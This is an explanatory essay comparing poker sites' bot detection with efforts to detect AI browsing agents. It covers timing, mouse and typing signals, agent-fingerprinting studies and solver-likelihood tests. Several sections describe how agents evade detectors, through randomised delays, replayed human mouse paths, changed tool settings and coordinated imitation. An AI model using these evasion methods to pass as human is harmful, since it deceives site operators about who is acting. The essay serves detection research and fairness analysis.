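# What online poker's fight against bots teaches about detecting AI agents online

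## Online poker, poker bots and AI agents

Online poker is poker played for money through a website or app. A poker bot is software that plays it without a person making the decisions. Poker sites have tried to keep bots out for more than twenty years. Other websites now face a similar problem with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, often by operating a web browser. How much of the poker sites' experience applies to AI agents depends on what the agents have in common with poker bots and on what is unique to poker.

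### How an online poker site works

A player opens an account, deposits money and takes a seat at a virtual table. The screen usually shows green felt, with a cartoon image and a username for each opponent, so players don't really know who they are playing against, as the reporter Kit Chellel explained in Bloomberg's 2024 podcast *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots*.

The best-known game is no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players post forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so that there is something to win. Each player then receives two cards that nobody else can see, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards then appear face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each stage. When it is their turn to act, players can fold and give up the hand, check or call to stay in, or raise. "No-limit"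 means that a raise can be as large as everything the player has on the table. The best five-card hand wins the pot, but a player also wins if everyone else folds, which is why bluffing works.

The site's server deals the cards and sends each player only the information that player is allowed to see, so a bot gets no more information than a person in the same seat would. The server also records every card, bet and decision in a hand history, which gives the site a fuller view of the game than any player has.

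The site earns its money from the rake, a cut of each pot, rather than by playing. The rake is often around 5 per cent, up to a fixed cap. If two players build a pot of $20, the winner might collect $19 and the site $1. Chellel put the sites' revenue at about $3 billion a year, on bets of perhaps $100 billion or more. In 2018 PokerStars, then the largest site, told regulators that it had dealt more than 172 billion hands, according to Card Player's *PokerStars To Pennsylvania*.

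The rake explains much of the hostility to bots. Players as a group always lose because the site keeps taking money out of the game, and anyone who wins steadily does so with other customers' deposits. A site needs people who lose slowly and enjoy themselves, but a good bot, which can play day and night without getting tired, makes them lose quickly. Chellel found that customers who kept losing to such bots complained, and that sites began to deploy technology against bots because they feared for their business. But bots also pay rake, and some private poker clubs have invited them in to keep the tables busy.

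### What a bot has to do

Every poker bot reads its own cards, the shared cards and how much each player has bet. It then decides what to do and acts, usually by sending the poker program a click or a keystroke.

WinHoldEm, a bot sold publicly in the mid-2000s, used screen-scraping to read the cards and bets from the image on the monitor. The programmer Jeff Atwood noted in Coding Horror's *The Rise of the PokerBots* that users had to lock the poker program's settings and the Windows display options to a known standard, or the bot could not find anything. According to a Wired article he quotes, software that analysed poker hands cost $25, and a year of the full package cost $200. The full package included the bot that played by itself and a module for collusion, through which players who were supposed to be competing could secretly share information during a game.

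Each job can leave its own kind of trace. Reading the table takes software, and a site can look for that software on the player's device. Deciding produces a long series of choices, and statistical analysis may reveal a pattern in them. Acting produces behavioural signals, which are measurements of how input arrives: response times, mouse paths, clicks, keystrokes and scrolling.

A player can also read the table and click the buttons but let a program make each decision, which is called real-time assistance (RTA). Checking for inhuman mouse movements will not detect this, because a person is moving the mouse.

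### How well machines play

WinHoldEm was known more for existing than for how it played. Stronger play came from separate work that treats poker as a mathematical problem. The aim is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player game is one that no opponent can beat on average. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays the game repeatedly and, at each decision, tallies how much better each alternative would have done. It then shifts towards the alternatives it most "regrets" not having chosen, and its average strategy moves closer to equilibrium. Many solvers, which are programs that compute a near-unexploitable strategy for a given situation, work this way.

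Polaris, from the University of Alberta, narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008 at heads-up (one against one) limit hold'em, a simpler game in which the rules fix the size of each bet. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes Polaris as a mixture of hand-written rules and equilibrium computation. No-limit hold'em took longer. Its heads-up version has more than 10^164 positions in its game tree. Chellel called the academic bots of the period "a bit of a laughingstock", which seems too harsh for limit hold'em, given Polaris's win.

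Commercial developers were building poker bots at the same time as university researchers. A group of Russian students, whose business players came to call the Bot Farm Corporation, entered their bot in the computer poker contests of 2012 and 2013. By Chellel's account, it beat programs from Alberta and Carnegie Mellon. In 2017 Carnegie Mellon's Libratus, which used over 15 million core-hours of computation, beat a group of elite professionals over 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit poker. Pluribus extended the result to games with several players in 2019.

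A bot doesn't have to be nearly that good to make money, because it plays against ordinary customers. Card Player describes a ring of bots that won an estimated $1.5 million at low-stakes tables on PokerStars. The ring was reported in 2015, two years before Libratus.

Language models came late to poker and played badly at first. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had fourteen of them play 5,000 hands each of heads-up no-limit against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program from a company that sells poker training. Such results are usually measured in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands, and a strong professional wins about 5 against normal opposition. Li and colleagues later used the same opponent to test how a model plays when given written guidance from poker experts, chosen to fit each decision.

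| Player, against GTO Wizard AI | Big blinds lost per 100 hands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136 | Provost and colleagues |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 65 | Provost and colleagues |
| Slumbot, champion poker program of 2018 | 19 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3, best model in the March 2026 test | 16 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, no guidance | 13 | Li and colleagues |
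| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | 6 | Li and colleagues |

So GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand, and within three years its successors were losing about as much as a former champion program. Some of their remaining losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2 per cent of the time, typically by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit. Speed and price were a bigger obstacle to using such a model at a real table. GPT-5.3's 5,000 hands cost $1,041, or about 21 cents each, and took 446 hours, or more than five minutes each, while online poker players have only seconds to act.

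Prices have since come down. The newest ranking, in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), covers 28 models at heads-up no-limit, with poker results up to 8 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra came first at about 22 cents a decision. Gemini 3.7 Flash came fifth at 1.4 cents, and the gap between their ratings implies that Astra would win only about 59 of every 100 matches between them. The models played only one another, so the ranking doesn't show how Astra would do against a solver or a room of human players.

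For someone who wants to run a poker bot, all this matters less than it might seem, because specialised programs already play better than language models and cost far less to run. A language model can also write the bot instead of playing itself. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues tested this skill in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* by entering model-written bots in a six-player tournament. Language models make more of a difference in the other two jobs, reading and acting, and on websites unrelated to poker.

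### AI agents that use a browser

A browser-operating agent works in a loop. The system gives the language model the user's request and a view of the current page, as an image or as text. The model picks an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Ordinary software carries out the action in the browser and the changed page goes back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent completes the task or stops without finishing it. The poker bot had the same three jobs, but WinHoldEm needed a screen laid out exactly as its programmer expected, while an agent can often use a page that nobody prepared it for.

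Such agents are now consumer products. Meta launched one called Muse on 8 September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people, just over 3 million, gave the agent at least one prompt a week, according to internal data from some weeks after the launch cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Users also let it spend money. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026).

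OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, started in September on a more expensive plan. On 2 December 2026, the company opened it to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Dots can sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of errands for Dots, such as watching several websites for a suitable apartment, or starting a refund request when a television the user has just bought goes on sale.

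Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move away from "agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human" and towards direct exchanges between customers' agents and businesses' agents. Until then, an agent can use the same pages of an online shop as human customers do, and the shop has to work out from the visit whether the visitor is a person or an agent.

### Three questions that detection can blur

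"Is this a bot?" combines three questions: whether software is acting, who controls it, and whether the site allows it. Even in ordinary cases, the answer to one may not settle the others.

| Case | Is software acting? | Who is in control? | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker bot on a site that bans bots | Yes | The bot's operator | No |
| Bot that a poker club has invited | Yes | The club or its supplier | Yes |
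| Player following a solver's advice during a hand (RTA) | No, the player clicks | The player, on a program's advice | No, on sites that ban RTA |
| Player with a heads-up display (HUD), software that shows statistics about opponents | No, the player clicks | The player | Depends on the site |
| One person playing five accounts by hand (multi-accounting) | No | One person behind five names | No |
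| Muse buying a present from an online shop | Yes | The shop's customer | Depends on the shop |

A test of mouse movements helps answer only the first question. It would treat the banned bot, the invited bot and the shopping agent alike, and it would pass the player with five accounts. Evidence that the five accounts share a device helps answer the second. The third depends on the site's rules, so no measurement of a visitor's behaviour can settle it. Whether a shop may refuse an agent sent by its own customer is still disputed.

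Detectors make mistakes even on the first question, and four terms describe how often. For example, a site might have 1,000 accounts, including 20 bots, and a detector that flags 30 accounts, including 15 of the bots.

- The **base rate** is the share of all accounts or sessions that really are automated, here 2 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of all real bots that the detector catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.
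- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, here 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent.
- A **false positive** is a human wrongly flagged as a bot, and here there are 15 of them.

### Where poker is a special case

Poker sites have some advantages that other websites may lack, the most important probably being the long record they have of each player. Luck dominates short stretches of poker, so it takes a great many hands to learn anything about how someone plays. Provost and colleagues dealt 5,000 hands to each model, even with a scoring method that removes enough luck to cut the number needed tenfold. A regular online player plays more hands than that under one account. By contrast, a visitor to an online shop may load six pages and leave, and a survey respondent may never come back.

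Poker has fixed rules and only a handful of legal moves at each decision. A solver can work out which moves are close to best, and the site can compare the player's choices with them. Other websites have no such benchmark for tasks like shopping for a sofa, because nobody can compute the correct way to browse.

A poker site that bans all bots can close an account once it has shown that software is making the decisions and playing the hands. A website that allows some agents and refuses others will also have to find out whose agent it is and what it is there to do.

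Finally, a poker account holds money. A site can freeze the balance of a suspected bot and compensate the players who lost to it. PokerStars banned the accounts in the 2015 ring and refunded the affected customers. Someone who uses an agent to copy a free website or fill in a questionnaire has usually deposited nothing, so if the site closes the agent's account, the operator is mainly left with the trouble of opening another.

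## Response times, mouse movements and typing

A site can measure how a player presses the buttons, regardless of who or what makes the decisions. The simplest measurement is response time, which a poker server can log without extra software as the delay (network lag included) between offering a player a decision and receiving the answer. The server can also add up how long each session lasts. Click positions, mouse paths and keystrokes happen on the player's own computer, so the poker program has to record them there and send them to the server. A website does the same with a short script in the page, which records the time of every mouse movement, button press, key press, key release and scroll.

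### From a log of events to a score

A few minutes of browsing can produce thousands of events, so the detector first reduces them to features, which are single numbers that describe the session. Typical features are the number of mouse-movement events per second, the average time the button stays down in a click, how much that time varies between clicks, and how long each key stays down.

The builders then train a classifier on sessions whose origin they already know. One common kind consists of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the length of the clicks varies by less than five milliseconds, and adds to or subtracts from the session's total based on the results. Training adds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The finished model converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

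The site still has to choose the score at which it acts. With a lower threshold, it catches more bots but also wrongly accuses more people.

### Constant delays, random delays and hard decisions

The simplest bot acts as soon as it has chosen an action, which may take a few thousandths of a second. Its operator soon adds a fixed pause, say three seconds, before every action. Each action then looks normal on its own, since people often take three seconds, but a few hundred together look strange because nobody takes exactly three seconds every time.

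In *Battle of Botcraft*, Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues (2009) used this kind of regularity to catch a working bot in World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game in which players kill monsters for virtual gold that they can sell for real money. They logged the mouse and keyboard input of 30 people playing for a total of 55 hours, and of a popular bot called Glider playing for 40 hours.

The gaps between people's key presses formed a smooth curve, with many short gaps and a long tail of longer ones. Glider's gaps had spikes at 1 second and 5.5 seconds, which suggested that the program used timers. Of Glider's gaps, 16.2 per cent were under a tenth of a second, against 3.2 per cent of people's. Glider finished every mouse drag within 0.3 seconds, while 43 per cent of people's drags took longer. For any distance, it moved the cursor at one of a few fixed speeds.

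A small neural network on the server learned these differences and recognised the bot 99.8 per cent of the time, after 40 seconds on average. Gianvecchio and colleagues called such measurements human observational proofs, because the site observes players without interrupting them with a test. All 40 hours of bot data came from Glider, run with ten different configurations, so the study shows how well a detector can learn one program. The researchers expected developers to respond with better bots, and their stated aim was to make those bots expensive to develop.

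Bot developers can make the delay random, which removes the spikes but leaves many other signs of automation. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor*, an announcement by the internet security company Cloudflare, that developers usually add random noise to a straight mouse path, whereas a human hand moves in arcs around the wrist, trembles at a characteristic frequency and needs a moment between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. Noise makes the path irregular but doesn't reproduce any of that structure.

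*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website could tell which of 14 language models was visiting. The models looked things up on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, all through the same browser-control software. A classifier could often identify the model, scoring up to 96 per cent on the most recognisable one, where guessing would score about 7. It relied mainly on how long each model paused and how much the pauses varied. Adding random delays between actions lowered the score sharply, but retraining the classifier on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. Some traces of the original timing had survived the delays, as had habits unrelated to timing, such as where on the page a model tends to click.

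Poker sites can also check whether a player takes longer over harder decisions. Suppose a bot waits a random two to six seconds before each action. Its average of four seconds looks normal, and so does the spread. But the site can use its hand histories to sort the delays by type of decision. It would find that the bot takes four seconds on average both to fold a worthless hand before the flop and to decide whether to call a bet for all its chips on the river. Most people would fold the worthless hand almost at once and take much longer over the call. The site can also grade the difficulty of a decision with a solver, since a decision is close when the two best moves are worth nearly the same.

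Honest players can fail this test too. Someone playing eight tables may be slow to make an easy fold because another table needed attention. Some good players deliberately act at an even pace, since opponents can read hesitation as a sign of weakness. A flat pattern of delays is therefore little more than a reason to look at an account.

### Matt Mazur's bot

The best-documented early case in poker comes from the bot's developer, Matt Mazur. His *Improving PokerStars's Bot Detection Techniques* contains the letters he exchanged with the PokerStars security team in October and November 2008, after the site closed his account and seized the money in it.

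Mazur's bot played heads-up "sit-and-go" games, two-player tournaments that start as soon as both seats are taken. Mazur himself would play 10 to 15 a day and rarely more than 25. The bot played 40 to 50 a day, which he guessed put it in the top 1 per cent of players by volume, and did so for many months before the suspension.

He had modeled the bot's clicks on his own. The PokerStars program kept a log on his computer of where he clicked, as he explained in *Modeling Human Clicking Behavior on PokerStars*. He played for a few hours, plotted his clicks on a picture of the table and had the bot scatter its clicks over each button in much the same way. For a few days he also had the cursor glide across the screen instead of jumping, but he thought this looked ridiculous and made it jump again.

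Mazur left other signs uncorrected. When he played himself, he clicked all over the table to open the hand history, switch chat tabs or bring a window to the front. The bot rarely clicked anything except the fold, call and raise buttons. For about 800 games in a row, it played only one type of tournament, at $6 plus a 25-cent fee, though he would have expected a person to try a higher stake now and then. One day, while he was out, the program that played the hands crashed but a second program kept entering new games, so the account sat out more than 20 in a row. Mazur came home and waited for the suspension, "but nothing ever happened."

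It is not known why PokerStars finally acted. Mazur thought the volume of play was probably a big factor, but he was not sure. The site's head of security had told him that it would welcome his suggestions but would not share details of how it detected bots. An operator learns only the date of a suspension. PokerStars may have missed the 20 abandoned games, or it may have noticed them and kept collecting evidence. The human-looking clicks may have delayed the suspension by months, or PokerStars may never have checked them. Mazur reasonably suspected that it never had, because a site that relied on click positions would be unlikely to keep them in a file the player could edit.

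Still, the case shows that an account could behave in several obviously odd ways for months without being closed, even at the site Mazur considered the hardest to fool.

### Seven browsing agents and 56 students

Mazur's jumping cursor appeared again in 2026, in consumer products from large companies. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded everything visitors did, then sent seven AI agents to it. Five were commercial: Manus (Meta), Comet (Perplexity), Claude for Chrome (Anthropic), and ChatGPT Agent and the Atlas browser (both OpenAI). The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, split between booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks three times each on their own computers.

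The clearest difference was in mouse movements. A student's cursor left a continuous trail between clicks, while an agent's appeared at the target with a single movement event, immediately followed by a button press and release.

Typing was nearly as distinctive, and it could also be used to tell the agents apart. A fast typist at 100 words a minute leaves about 120 milliseconds between keys, and none of the agents had gaps close to that length.

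| Agent | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field directly; typed only when told to | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed only the last 20 characters of a longer text | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut | Not applicable | 66.6 ms |
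| Atlas, Comet | Pasted | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The students often pressed the next key before letting go of the last one, and their timing varied far more than any agent's. Skyvern tended to type an answer, delete it all and type another version. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut. Agents scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled for longer and more variably.

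Wang and colleagues condensed all this into 50 behavioural features and trained a classifier to sort visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for humans. On visits held back from training, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.9994. This score combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

The test visits behind that figure involved the same three tasks as the training visits. When the researchers trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights, so a detector that has learned how Manus shops may not recognise Manus booking a flight. The score also drops when the classifier confuses one agent with another, so these results may overstate the risk of mistaking an agent for a person. Adding the browser fingerprint, the set of technical properties by which a site can recognise a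 browser or device, brought the scores back above 0.93.

The same seven agents then visited the site with Cloudflare's free bot protection switched on, including the setting that blocks AI bots. Six completed all the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself and is listed in the company's directory of bots.

Wang and colleagues' seven-to-one result against Cloudflare's free controls isn't a fair comparison. Their classifier had trained on these agents, on this site, while Cloudflare's controls are aimed largely at crawlers that copy pages in bulk. But a small publisher who ticks the "block AI bots" box may well expect it to stop a shopping agent, and in this test it mostly didn't.

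### Commercial systems

Cloudflare offers its paying customers a behavioural system called Precursor, which Elmore and Wolters describe in their announcement. Cloudflare inserts a script into each page as the page passes through its network. The script collects mouse, keyboard and focus events throughout the visit and sends them back in batches. Separate programs then compare these events to check, for instance, whether the mouse moved only while the page was visible. The record builds up over the whole session, so a bot can't erase it by reloading the page. To protect privacy, the script records the rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor pressed.

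The reasoning behind the long record is the same as in poker. Looking human for twenty minutes is harder for a program than looking human for one click on a checkbox. It is difficult for outsiders to judge whether this works in Precursor, because Elmore and Wolters give no accuracy figures.

Many visits end before such a record exists. Akamai, another company that delivers and protects websites, worked on this problem in August 2026. It compares mouse events to words, because one word reveals little about who wrote a sentence but the order and rhythm of a few words can reveal more. Its model is a transformer, the design behind language models, and learns how each event in a short sequence relates to all the others. A person's cursor wanders and backtracks a lot, whereas an agent's appears, goes straight to its target and clicks, often with gaps of two to three seconds while the language model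 generates the next action.

Most of the people Akamai's model wrongly flagged had opened a page, clicked one link and left. They had behaved efficiently, and such short visits provided little other evidence. Akamai expects richer training to help, but some of the problem seems inherent, because a person who knows exactly where to click leaves a record very similar to an agent's.

### Machine nature or unpolished tools

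All these differences may be inherent to language models, in which case the signals should last. But they may also exist only because nobody has bothered to make the software that carries out the model's actions move the mouse and type like a person, and the signals will then last until somebody does.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected the first but found mostly the second. They recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude carrying out ten kinds of web task through Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling a browser from a program. They took their human data from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions and used simulated data for ordinary bots.

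The researchers first trained four classifiers the traditional way, to tell humans from bots, and then tested them on agents. Three of the four classified between 30 and 39 per cent of the agent sessions as human. The agents resembled neither group that the classifiers had been trained on, and their typical score was not far above the dividing line. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category and retrained the classifiers, they missed no agents in any of the 30 training runs.

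The fourth of the original classifiers had caught every agent anyway. Choudhary and colleagues call this coincidental, because it relied on missing scroll and mouse events and was not built to recognise agents. That seems a little harsh, since their own successful detector relies on much the same missing events.

They then removed features one by one to see how few the classifier needed. With two features, the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long clicks last, it caught every agent and flagged no visitors from the other groups. With one feature, it caught every agent only because it labelled every visitor an agent, which shows why a detector shouldn't be judged by recall alone.

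The four features that proved unnecessary matter more for the larger question, because the researchers had designed them to capture the way an agent pauses, thinks and then acts in a burst. The agents were detectable because Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. They remained detectable after every attempt the researchers made to disguise the mouse paths while still using Playwright. The researchers tested only one model with one tool, and they expect an agent that delivers its input another way would probably escape detection.

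The typing speeds found by Wang and colleagues have a similar origin. Skyvern's source code sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys, and the average gap on the test site was 9.5 milliseconds. The delay is a number in a settings file that a programmer could change in a minute.

Asking the model to act human is less effective than changing the tool. In the forum task, Wang and colleagues told the agents to type their replies instead of pasting them. Only Claude for Chrome switched to typing, and it left almost no time between keystrokes. The prompt got the model to type, but the software beneath the model still set the timing of each keystroke.

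AgentShield, a system by Ali, Karim and colleagues, looks for this gap. According to *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), it presents visitors with changing forms and measures how much the mouse moves, how long keys stay down and how quickly the visitor reacts to a field. Its tests included agents instructed to imitate people. AgentShield flagged every session in which an agent ran on its default settings, but the comparison used only 11 human sessions, produced by six of the study's authors. That is far too few to estimate how often it would wrongly flag ordinary customers.

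*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026), published in IEEE Access, compared defences against increasingly sophisticated bots on two purpose-built websites. A supervised classifier detected all the artificially generated mouse movement. Recorded human movement was harder to detect. The classifier still caught most recordings taken from a different site, because the movements didn't suit the task. For recordings from the same site, the effective defence was to check whether each new path matched an earlier one too closely. The study concludes that no single technique is enough.

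Measuring a replayed human movement more finely won't help detect it, because a person originally made it. The site has to check whether it has seen the movement before. A poker site can search its long record of the account, but a shop has no earlier movements from a first-time visitor to compare.

Timing between actions may be the most durable of these signals because it depends partly on the model, not just the browser-control program. A model needs time to process each new page, and Lugoloobi and colleagues could tell models apart by their pauses even though all 14 used the same program. But the program also mattered, since a classifier trained on agents using one program did little better than chance on agents using another. In a November 2026 stress test, Nilforushan and colleagues found that coordinated imitation passed most checks, but timing between actions remained a possible signal.

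On balance, the evidence suggests that these signals mainly catch unpolished tools. The near-perfect detection scores of 2026 came from tests on agents whose makers had done little or nothing to hide them, and there is no particular reason for an honest shopping agent to move its cursor in human-like arcs. The scores are much weaker evidence that detection works against an operator who is trying to pass as human, which is the case poker sites have always had to deal with.

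### People whose input looks automated

The same measurements can also lead detectors to misclassify people as bots, because many people use a computer without producing the input that these detectors treat as human.

A blind person using a screen reader usually navigates with the keyboard and may never move the mouse. Voice-control software can click a button without any mouse movement beforehand. Dictated text arrives several words at a time. A password manager fills in a name and password without keystrokes, which is close to what Claude for Chrome does by default. Someone with a motor impairment may hold keys down for much longer than the students did, or use a switch that makes every press the same length.

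The studies can't show how often such people would be flagged, because their human samples include few or none of them. Wang and colleagues recruited undergraduates. The people in the data used by Choudhary and colleagues solved visual puzzles with a mouse, so none of them relied on a keyboard alone. Nilforushan and colleagues say their false-alarm rate does not cover certain conditions, including the use of assistive tools. Reports of "no false positives" in this literature therefore apply mostly to able-bodied people using a mouse.

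Some individual checks look like they could mistake people for bots. One example Elmore and Wolters give for Precursor is a check that keyboard events occur only when the visitor has selected a text field. People who navigate by keyboard use Tab and the arrow keys to move around a page, mostly with no text field selected. Cloudflare may well allow for this, and the check is one signal among many, but the announcement doesn't mention assistive technology.

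Legitimate poker players can also produce input that looks automated. Mazur pointed out to PokerStars that it allowed many scripts that help people play several tables at once, for example by moving windows or turning a keystroke into a click. Players who use these scripts still make every decision themselves, but their input looks mechanical. Mazur advised the security team to treat odd mouse behaviour as a reason to investigate further, alongside everything else it knew about the account. A poker site can do that because it has staff to review cases and can watch a suspect for another month. A website that must decide within seconds whether to show a page cannot wait that long, and a blind customer it turns away may have nobody to write to.

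## Statistical patterns in the decisions themselves

A poker site can ignore how a player presses the buttons and study only the player's decisions. This method treats blind customers like anyone else, because a fold counts the same whether it was made with a mouse, a switch or a keyboard. It can also expose a player whose mouse movements are human but who takes advice from a solver. But good players now learn from solvers, so an honest player's decisions can resemble a program's.

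### From hand histories to a profile

A single hand reveals very little about a player, so the site counts choices over thousands of hands and turns them into frequencies.

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Voluntarily put money in pot (VPIP) | Share of hands in which the player chose to pay to play, leaving out forced blinds |
| Pre-flop raise | Share of hands in which the player raised before the flop |
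| Three-bet | How often the player re-raises after someone else has raised |
| Continuation bet | How often the player raises before the flop and then bets again on it |
| Went to showdown | Of the hands in which the player saw the flop, the share that ended with the remaining players showing their cards |
| Bet size | The player's bets as a share of the pot, in each type of situation |

A player who is dealt 1,000 hands and voluntarily puts money in the pot in 240 of them has a VPIP of 24 per cent. Players who act last can profitably play more hands, so the site can split each statistic by seat and describe a player's style with a few dozen numbers.

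Outsiders can build such profiles too. For *Beyond Chance* (2014), Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder bought records of 76.9 million hands from a company that collected them by watching the tables of a large poker site. The records covered more than 600,000 players, but 59 per cent had played fewer than 100 hands in the data. The most active 1 per cent accounted for more than half of all play. Profiles are therefore most reliable for the heaviest players, and a bot that plays day and night is likely to be one of them.

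The site's own profiles can be more detailed because the site also knows which cards an account folded and can check how the account plays a particular hand in a particular situation. Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, suggests in *RTS 11 limiting collusion and cheating* that sites record play down to the individual bet and investigate "unusual gameplay statistics" where appropriate.

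### Accounts that play alike

Copies of the same program follow the same strategy, so their statistics should converge as they play more hands. A site can look for this convergence without knowing anything about good poker.

The best-known early case began on a poker forum in July 2010, when a player posted his suspicions about three PokerStars accounts. They played alike, and had twice moved down to lower stakes after almost the same number of hands. PokerTableRatings, a website that tracked the results of millions of online players, then searched its records and found ten such accounts. *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* (Marcus, 2010) summarises what the website published.

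PokerTableRatings listed 28 statistics for each account and used six of them to calculate a Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance extended to six dimensions. For two accounts A and B, it is the square root of

(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₆ − b₆)²

where a₁ is A's value for the first statistic, b₁ is B's, and so on. The comparison covered everyone who had played at least 100,000 hands that year at the $0.25/$0.50 tables. Over that many hands, chance moves a statistic such as VPIP by only a fraction of a percentage point.

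The ten accounts were all within 2.39 of one another. The nearest other player was 32.94 from the suspected bot that PokerTableRatings used as its reference point. If all six statistics were percentages, those distances correspond to typical differences of about 1 and 13 percentage points per statistic.

The gap between 2.39 and 32.94 is better evidence than the small distances, because some pair of players has to be the closest in any large group. If these accounts had belonged to people who happened to have similar styles, there should have been other players at distances of 5, 10 and 20. The calculation is rough, because a statistic that varies a lot between players counts for more than one that hardly varies. A more careful version would divide each difference by the normal spread of that statistic.

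Two other findings did not depend on the distances. All ten accounts moved down from $1/$2 to $0.50/$1 and then to $0.25/$0.50 at about the same times, even though they were winning, and winning players normally have no reason to move down. Each account also had the odd habit of always betting on the flop, sometimes with all its chips, when it was in the big blind, nobody had raised before the flop and everyone checked to it. If an opponent called or raised a smaller bet, the account folded to any further betting.

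PokerStars told the forum that its own investigation had already reached the same conclusion, and that it had left the accounts open while it looked for others connected to them. It closed the accounts on 17 July. *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling* (Dance, 2011) reports that the site returned more than $57,000 to players who had lost to the ten bots. Dance credits the tip-off to Bryan Taylor, a professional player whom PokerStars later hired. Taylor had noticed that three of his most frequent opponents played suspiciously alike.

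In 2015 players at the site lost far more, an estimated $1.5 million, to a single ring. Card Player reported that the ring was Eastern European and played pot-limit Omaha, a game in which each player gets four private cards and no bet can exceed the size of the pot. The magazine doesn't describe the evidence against the ring. But a similarity test would work as well for Omaha as for hold'em, because it compares accounts with one another and doesn't require a model of correct play.

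Similar play doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. In 2011 Shanky Technologies openly sold a poker bot for $129 a year. Its co-founder told Dance that it had sold 5,000 copies and that the poker site Full Tilt had banned more than 400 of its customers. Two strangers who ran this bot on the same settings would have had nearly identical statistics. A site that treated them as a ring would have been right that they used the same bot but wrong that they were working together.

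Buyers could also program their own playing style into the Shanky bot, which would make their accounts play less alike. A bot farm can vary its copies in the same way. But every departure from the strongest available strategy costs some money, and the copies may still share a quirk in a rare situation even when their overall statistics differ.

Hand analysis can now produce very long lists of suspects. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an anonymous analyst named 11,469 suspected bot accounts at a site called QQPK and attributed more than 70 per cent of the 24 million hands reviewed to bots. *AI Poker Bots* (Patrickson) reports that QQPK banned 724 accounts for automated play in its first sweep that month. The site may have been slow to act, or the analyst may have accused too many people, but we can't tell which from the two totals alone.

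### Closeness to solver play

Similarity tests are good at finding many copies of one program, but they can't detect a single player with a solver open on another screen. To detect this, a site can check whether the player's choices fit a solver's better than a human's.

A solver's strategy is usually a set of probabilities. In a given situation, it might bet 60 per cent of the time and check the rest, so that opponents can't work out its cards from its action. The log-likelihood ratio uses these probabilities to compare two explanations of a player's record, namely that the choices follow the solver or that they follow the habits of the human population:

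log-likelihood ratio = sum over all decisions of ln(solver's probability of the action ÷ human population's probability of the action)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the unit of evidence is the nat. Each decision adds to the total if the solver would take that action more often than humans do, and subtracts from it if the solver would take it less often. A total of 6.9 nats means that the whole record is about 1,000 times as probable for a solver as for a human. (That is not the same as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the player cheated, which also depend on how many players cheat.)

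Suppose that the solver bets 60 per cent of the time in some spot, and humans bet 80 per cent of the time.

| Action | Solver | Humans | Evidence from one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 60% | 80% | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80) = −0.288 |
| Check | 40% | 20% | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) = +0.693 |

A player who copies the solver bets 60 per cent of the time and checks 40 per cent, so each decision adds an average of 0.6 × (−0.288) + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.105 nats to the player's total. At that rate, the total reaches 6.9 nats after about 66 decisions. An ordinary human, who bets 80 per cent of the time, averages −0.092 nats per decision, so that player's total tends to fall.

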